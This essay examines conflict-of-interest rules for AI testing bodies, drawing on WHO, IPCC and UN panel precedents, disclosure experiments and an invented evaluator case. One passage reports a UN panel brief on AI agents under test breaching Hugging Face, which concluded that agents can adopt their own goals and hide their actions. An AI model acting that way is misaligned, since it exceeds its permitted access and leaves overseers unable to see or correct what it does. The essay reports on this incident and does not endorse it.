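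Cédric O was France's digital minister until 2022 and later became an adviser to Mistral and one of its shareholders. Former French ministers need clearance from a public ethics authority, the HATVP, before taking a private job within three years of leaving office. The HATVP can forbid the job, whereas the British committee that considered Rishi Sunak's move to Anthropic could only give advice. But clearance to work for a company doesn't settle whether a former minister should advise the government on that company's industry while owning shares in the company.

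### The Japanese director's two jobs

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 under Akiko Murakami, who was also an executive at Sompo Japan, a large insurer. Her public biographies have listed both jobs. A second job at an insurer is less troubling than one at a frontier developer, because an insurer has no model of its own for the institute to test. Still, insurers use AI and may sell cover against its failures, so official guidance on what counts as safe AI can affect their costs and products. The public can see from her biographies where a conflict might arise, but not which decisions she should leave to someone else.

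## Conflict rules for an international AI agency

No international body yet tests frontier models, but governments have begun to discuss one. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, noted their call to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models pass certain levels of capability. Such an agency would probably hire from the same small field as the British and American institutes, so it would face the same conflicts of interest, along with some new ones.

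### What changes when the employer is international

International officials usually have immunity from national courts for what they do in their jobs. An American who moved from CAISI to the agency would also no longer be covered by 18 U.S.C. 208, the criminal statute on financial conflicts of interest, unless she stayed on the US government's payroll. The agency would have to write its own rules, and its main penalty would be dismissal, which wouldn't deter someone who is already about to leave for an AI developer.

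States would want to influence the agency's findings as much as companies would. An official on a two-year loan from her government depends on it for her next promotion, which gives her much the same reason to please it as the hope of a job at Anthropic would give her to please Anthropic. A declaration form that covers only ties to companies would not record this conflict.

A staff member's nationality also tends to match that of their former employer, because most frontier developers are in the United States and most of their strongest rivals are in China. If the agency barred Americans from testing American models, it would lose many of the people who know those models best, but if it ignored nationality, other governments might not believe the results. A member state could also use the overlap to object to a candidate's former employer for political reasons and call it a conflict of interest,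 as the White House may have done with Collin Burns.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, offers a partial model. Its statute forbids staff to take instructions from anyone outside the agency or to reveal industrial secrets they learn at work. But a state can refuse to accept a particular inspector. If an AI agency gave states a similar veto over evaluators, the United States or China could keep out the most thorough ones.

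### The influenza advisers the WHO would not name

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that a new strain of H1N1 influenza had caused a pandemic. It acted on the advice of an emergency committee of outside experts but named only the chair, saying it was protecting the other members from outside pressure while they worked. Several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect once the WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration was worth a great deal to drug companies.

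A year later the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism published an investigation into earlier WHO advice. Experts who helped to prepare its 2004 guidance on stockpiling antiviral drugs had done paid work for Roche or GlaxoSmithKline, which sold those drugs. They had declared such work in scientific journals, but the WHO had not mentioned it in the guidance. The WHO did not name the members of the emergency committee until August 2010, when it announced that the pandemic was over. Several had declared consultancy work for drug and vaccine makers or research money from them.

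In 2011, an independent review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but it criticised the secrecy and called for more open procedures on conflicts of interest. The WHO now names the members of its emergency committees.

The secrecy did the WHO more harm than the advisers' ties did. Once the public had learned of those ties from journalists, even a finding of no wrongdoing two years after the pandemic declaration could not fully repair the damage. The WHO still had a fair reason to withhold the names, and that reason would be stronger for an AI agency, whose evaluators might have to worry about foreign intelligence services as well as lobbyists. An agency could publish each tester's interests without the tester's name. Outsiders could then see that a tester owned shares in a developer, but they couldn't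 check that the tester had declared everything.

### The IPCC's confidential forms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose volunteer scientists assess climate change research for governments, had no conflict-of-interest policy until 2011. Errors in its 2007 report, including a false claim about how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt, led to a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. The council recommended a "rigorous conflict of interest policy" covering everyone from the chair to technical staff. The IPCC (2011) cited this recommendation when it adopted its policy.

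The current version of the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, which the panel amended in Sofia (IPCC, 2024), defines a conflict as a current interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give any person or organisation an unfair advantage. The policy treats strong opinions separately as "bias", which the IPCC handles by choosing authors with different views. The same approach would suit the dispute over effective altruism at the AI institutes. The biodiversity panel IPBES used nearly the same definitions in its 2012 draft policy.

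Past interests do not count if they have ended and cannot reasonably affect current behaviour. A pending job application counts, but the mere possibility of a future job does not. These rules work fairly well for a professor who once consulted for an oil company, but they are too lenient for an AI evaluator who left OpenAI a month ago and has sold her shares. She could argue that she had no conflict, whereas the American impartiality rule would cover her former employer for a year.

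Each IPCC author fills in a form on employment, research funding, investments, patents and other ties, and updates it annually. An author with a conflict can sell the interest or stay out of the relevant discussions. The leaders of the author's working group judge the form and can refer hard cases to a committee of the IPCC's elected executive members and two legal experts from UN bodies. In 2013 the committee asked for more information from a member of the Bureau, the group of scientists who lead the IPCC, and then cleared that person, according to the IPCC (2018). The forms stay confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the end of the assessment cycle.

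The IPCC may keep an author with an unresolved conflict if the author makes a unique contribution and the conflict can be managed, but the committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons. An AI agency with few qualified evaluators would need a similar exception, and the duty to publish makes this one better than the private authorisations that American agencies can give. Unfortunately, the committee can still keep the whole file secret if it finds no conflict.

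The *Guardian* and a team of journalists from other countries tested the IPCC's policy in 2026 by examining the 223 lead authors in its working group on reducing emissions. They found 20 cases that raised strong concerns, 11 of them involving Saudi Arabia, according to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. One of the 14 lead authors on the energy systems chapter was an employee of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. The IPCC listed his affiliation as Imperial College London, where he had an honorary post. In March its conflict committee had reported no conflicts among the authors selected for the coming assessment.

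The form has a specific question about pay from commercial bodies with an interest in the subject, and an oil company has an obvious interest in how quickly the world stops using oil. A defender could reply that an assessment of the energy industry needs people who know it, and that thirteen colleagues could stop one author from slanting a chapter. The policy also describes a conflict as the chance of a "direct and material gain" from an IPCC report, and an ordinary employee may not get one, but that reading is too generous to the committee given the form's question about pay. Because the forms are secret, nobody outside can tell whether the committee considered the oil company's interest and decided it was not a conflict, or never looked closely.

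The committee's judgement is harder to trust because its members judge colleagues with whom they run the organisation, although they must recuse themselves from their own cases. In 2011 the IPCC also set up a group of experts, chosen by the heads of two UN bodies, who could advise the committee, but the 2024 policy does not mention this group.

Prizes can also influence the IPCC's leaders. Bosmann-Delzon, in *En el IPCC, el regalo envenenado del petróleo malasio para una copresidenta*, reported that a co-chair of the same working group won an environmental award in 2024, a year after her election. The award came from a fund created by three oil companies, including Malaysia's state-owned Petronas. The disclosure form has no question about prizes, although a general question at the end would cover them. The award doesn't show that she favoured oil companies, but her case combines a company's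 influence with that of her own government, as conflicts at an AI agency often would.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The closest existing body to an international AI agency is the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which reviews research on the opportunities and risks of civilian AI but does not regulate companies. The UN General Assembly founded it in August 2025 through a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep disclosing them after appointment. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve.

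These rules leave out most of what should happen after disclosure. The resolution does not require anyone to publish the declarations, name anyone to judge them or provide for recusal. It is stricter about donors to the panel, whose contributions must be public. The gaps resulted partly from disagreement. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and richer countries fiercely opposed it, while nearly everyone wanted protection from big technology companies. Unable to agree on detailed principles, the governments adopted a vague text and left the panel's leaders to write its procedures.

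When Guterres presented his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 applicants, he described them as "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to the UN's transcript. That was true only in the sense that they would serve in a personal capacity. Four of them had their main jobs at large American technology companies, and a fifth worked for a bank that the Russian state controls. The UN's *Panel Members* gives their countries and employers:

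| Member | Country on the UN's list | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Sberbank |

The two members counted as American are professors in Minnesota and Colorado, while the four who work at American companies are all listed under other countries. The limit on nationality therefore capped the number of American citizens but not the number of people from American companies. The limit on affiliation didn't cap that number either, because each of the four has a different employer. Six more members listed under other countries hold posts at American universities, including Savarese, who also teaches at Stanford. A professor in the United States may be independent of its government, or may depend on it for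 a visa or a research grant.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the UN's account of the meeting. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate objected mainly that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The United States also criticized the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. That criticism had some merit, because three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates and the resolution did not require them to publish the interests they saw.

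Ukraine made the only complaint about a particular member's interests. Its delegate objected to Neznamov, saying that he managed a leading state-owned bank and had a potential conflict of interest. Neznamov is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and does not run the bank, so the delegate overstated his role. The concern was still reasonable, because the bank develops AI models and Neznamov also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine supported the panel itself and could not vote against one member without voting against the whole list. The delegates had no procedure for checking his declaration to settle the matter.

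At the same meeting the United Kingdom urged the panel to agree and publish its working procedures. The panel's preliminary report in July did little to meet that request. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) found no declarations of members' interests in the report. The report named the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors, but did not give the amounts or conditions. Dignum disclosed that she had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

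They also complained that the report concentrated on frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched the research interests of some prominent members. They thought readers needed to know how the panel had chosen its priorities, but they did not doubt those members' integrity. The Citizens had made much the same complaint about the UK taskforce in 2023, though it was more suspicious of the people involved.

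The panel's secretariat creates another possible conflict. The UN's envoy for digital technologies coordinates it, and its members include staff of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, according to the UN's *FAQ*. In July 2026 the ITU was also helping to convene a commission on AI, Common Dreams reported. The chief executive of Salesforce was a co-chair of the commission, and its members included the head of Amazon and an Anthropic co-founder. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews the panel's findings. That limits the risk, but people who organise meetings and prepare documents can still influence a panel of part-time experts who mostly meet online.

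The dispute became more serious in September, when the panel assessed a named company for the first time, in a brief on the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Four days later, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The UN conceded that members had "conflicts" of interest, but this is not an admission that those interests affected the brief.

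One such tie was already public. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, founded LawZero with early support from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. That donor could in theory profit from a report that damaged OpenAI. But Bengio's comments on the incident questioned how AI agents "are currently trained", a criticism that also applies to Anthropic's agents, so the brief is poor evidence of favouritism. If the panel had published his declaration with the brief, readers could have weighed the connection without waiting for a newspaper to report it.

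Google DeepMind and Meta employees can sit on the UN's panel but not on the EU's, whose members should be independent of every AI provider, according to the European Commission (2025).

### Does disclosure make advice better?

Nearly all these bodies rely first on disclosure, but experiments give some reason to doubt that disclosure works by itself. The best known is *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore. They asked about 150 Carnegie Mellon students to act as estimators or advisers. Estimators guessed the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Advisers could examine the jar closely and sent the estimators a suggested figure.

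Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group the advisers did too. In the other two groups advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of those groups the estimator knew about this incentive. The average results were roughly as follows:

| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16.50 | $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
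| High guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

After disclosure, the advisers raised their suggestions by about $4. Estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between the suggestion and their own guess grew from about $3 to $6. But that extra $3 of caution did not offset the extra $4 of exaggeration, so they guessed less accurately and earned less than if they had not known about the conflict.

Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount the advice, or because they feel free to do so after giving fair warning. In follow-up experiments published in 2011, they found evidence for both explanations. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they could see unbiased advice next to it.

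Disclosure should work better at an AI agency than it did in this experiment. A student guessing the value of a jar had no reputation to protect and never met the estimator again, while an evaluator's colleagues can rerun her tests. Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts of interest. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could refuse a conflict were more likely to do so when they would have to disclose it. An evaluator who knows the public will see her shares may sell them before she applies.

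Expert readers don't necessarily use disclosures well. In a trial published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues randomly chose which reviewers at an American medical journal would see authors' conflict-of-interest statements. Across about 3,000 reviews, those who saw the statements gave papers almost the same ratings as those who didn't. The reviewers may have judged the papers correctly on their merits, or they may not have known how much to adjust for a conflict. Either way, a government receiving an agency's report would probably learn more from a second team's results than from a list of the first team's shareholdings.

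### An evaluator with shares she cannot sell

An invented case shows how the main remedies would work. Marta, a Portuguese researcher, leaves a private American AI company after four years to join an international agency. Her shares in the company are worth $500,000 and her new salary is $150,000. The company lets shareholders sell once a year, and the next sale is nine months away. The agency tests models from five competing developers, including her old employer. She is one of its four computer security specialists.

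The agency could first require her to sell her shares at a fixed price, as DSIT did with Ian Hogarth. She would receive $500,000 whatever the shares were worth nine months later. If they doubled, she would give up another $500,000, which is more than three years' salary. Many good candidates would refuse the job for that reason. The agency would also need a buyer willing to commit on her first day. It shouldn't buy the shares itself, because it would then own part of a company it tests. It could instead ask a charity to buy them and keep any gain.

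A fixed price would remove most of Marta's interest in the share price, but the company might have to approve the transfer. If so, it could delay a sale that mattered a great deal to her while she was testing its models. She would also still have friends at the company and might hope to go back.

If Marta can't sell yet, she could recuse herself. If she stayed out of tests on her old employer's models, the agency would lose perhaps a fifth of her work. But all five developers compete, so a strict recusal would cover every model, as Paul Christiano's does at CAISI. That would leave the agency without a quarter of its security specialists for nine months. Even then, she might help design a general test that happened to suit her old employer's models.

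An information barrier would let her do more. The agency would keep its files on her old employer out of her reach, record who opened confidential results and forbid her to pass on what she learned to any company or government. The barrier would require separate computer systems, and her colleagues could not consult the person who knew that company's models best. It also would not change her motives, so she could still treat a competitor harshly to raise the value of her shares. The system's records would not show what she told a former colleague in private.

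The agency could bar an evaluator from working for any developer for a year after she leaves. Paying her for that year would cost $150,000, but without the pay, people without savings would be less likely to apply. The agency might struggle to enforce the rule in a national court, but it could hold back part of her pay until the year was over. It could also make developers promise not to hire recent evaluators as a condition of taking part in its testing.

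A cooling-off period would not address the shares she owns while she is at the agency. It also would not normally stop her from joining the Portuguese government or another state's AI programme, where her knowledge of foreign models could be just as valuable. The models she had tested would probably be out of date by the end of the year, but the methods used to test them might not be, and a developer would gladly pay to know what the agency's testers look for.

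The remedies work better in sequence than as alternatives. Marta could stay out of all model tests until the sale is complete, then avoid only her old employer's models for the rest of her first year. The information barrier would last throughout her time at the agency, and the cooling-off period would begin when she left. Most of the disruption would come in the first nine months, and the agency could reduce it by agreeing on the sale before she starts.

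### What the proposals say about staffing

Published proposals cover expert panels in more detail than the staff of an agency that tests models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an expert committee whose members had "no direct ties to either industry or government". The UN did not adopt that standard, which would have excluded the four technology company employees and probably Neznamov. Depending on what counts as a direct tie, it might also have excluded Yutaka Matsuo, a Tokyo professor who chairs a Japanese government committee on AI strategy.

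A testing agency could not easily follow the same rule. A panel made up only of professors can review published research, but many of the best model testers come from developers. The rule would work if "no direct ties" meant no current ties, and Marta could then join after selling her shares.

Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish every member's declaration of interests and to set up a standing conflict committee with rules on recusal. They also propose pooled funding, so that no government pays for a particular report, and a clear separation between the scientists and the secretariat. These ideas would suit an agency well, but publishing every junior tester's investments could make it harder to recruit and might help a foreign government find staff who need money.

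Lewis Ho and colleagues warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that an international research project on AI safety could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced models. A long cooling-off period would make this worse by keeping those researchers away for an extra year. According to dpa-AFX, the September 2026 call for an international institution addressed its powers but not its staffing.

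The precedents support three further rules, which are inferences and not part of any of these proposals. An agency should have outsiders judge conflicts, to avoid the IPCC's arrangement, in which leaders have to judge their own colleagues. It should publish its reasons both when it makes an exception and when it clears someone after a serious complaint. Its limits on seats per nationality should also count the country where a person's employer has its headquarters, or one company could fill several seats with people of different nationalities.

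For the most important tests, the agency could use two teams whose members come from different countries and different former employers, and publish their results side by side. This would cost nearly twice as much and might be impossible in the agency's first years. But it would give readers a second opinion from someone without the same interest, which people in Cain's first experiment lacked.
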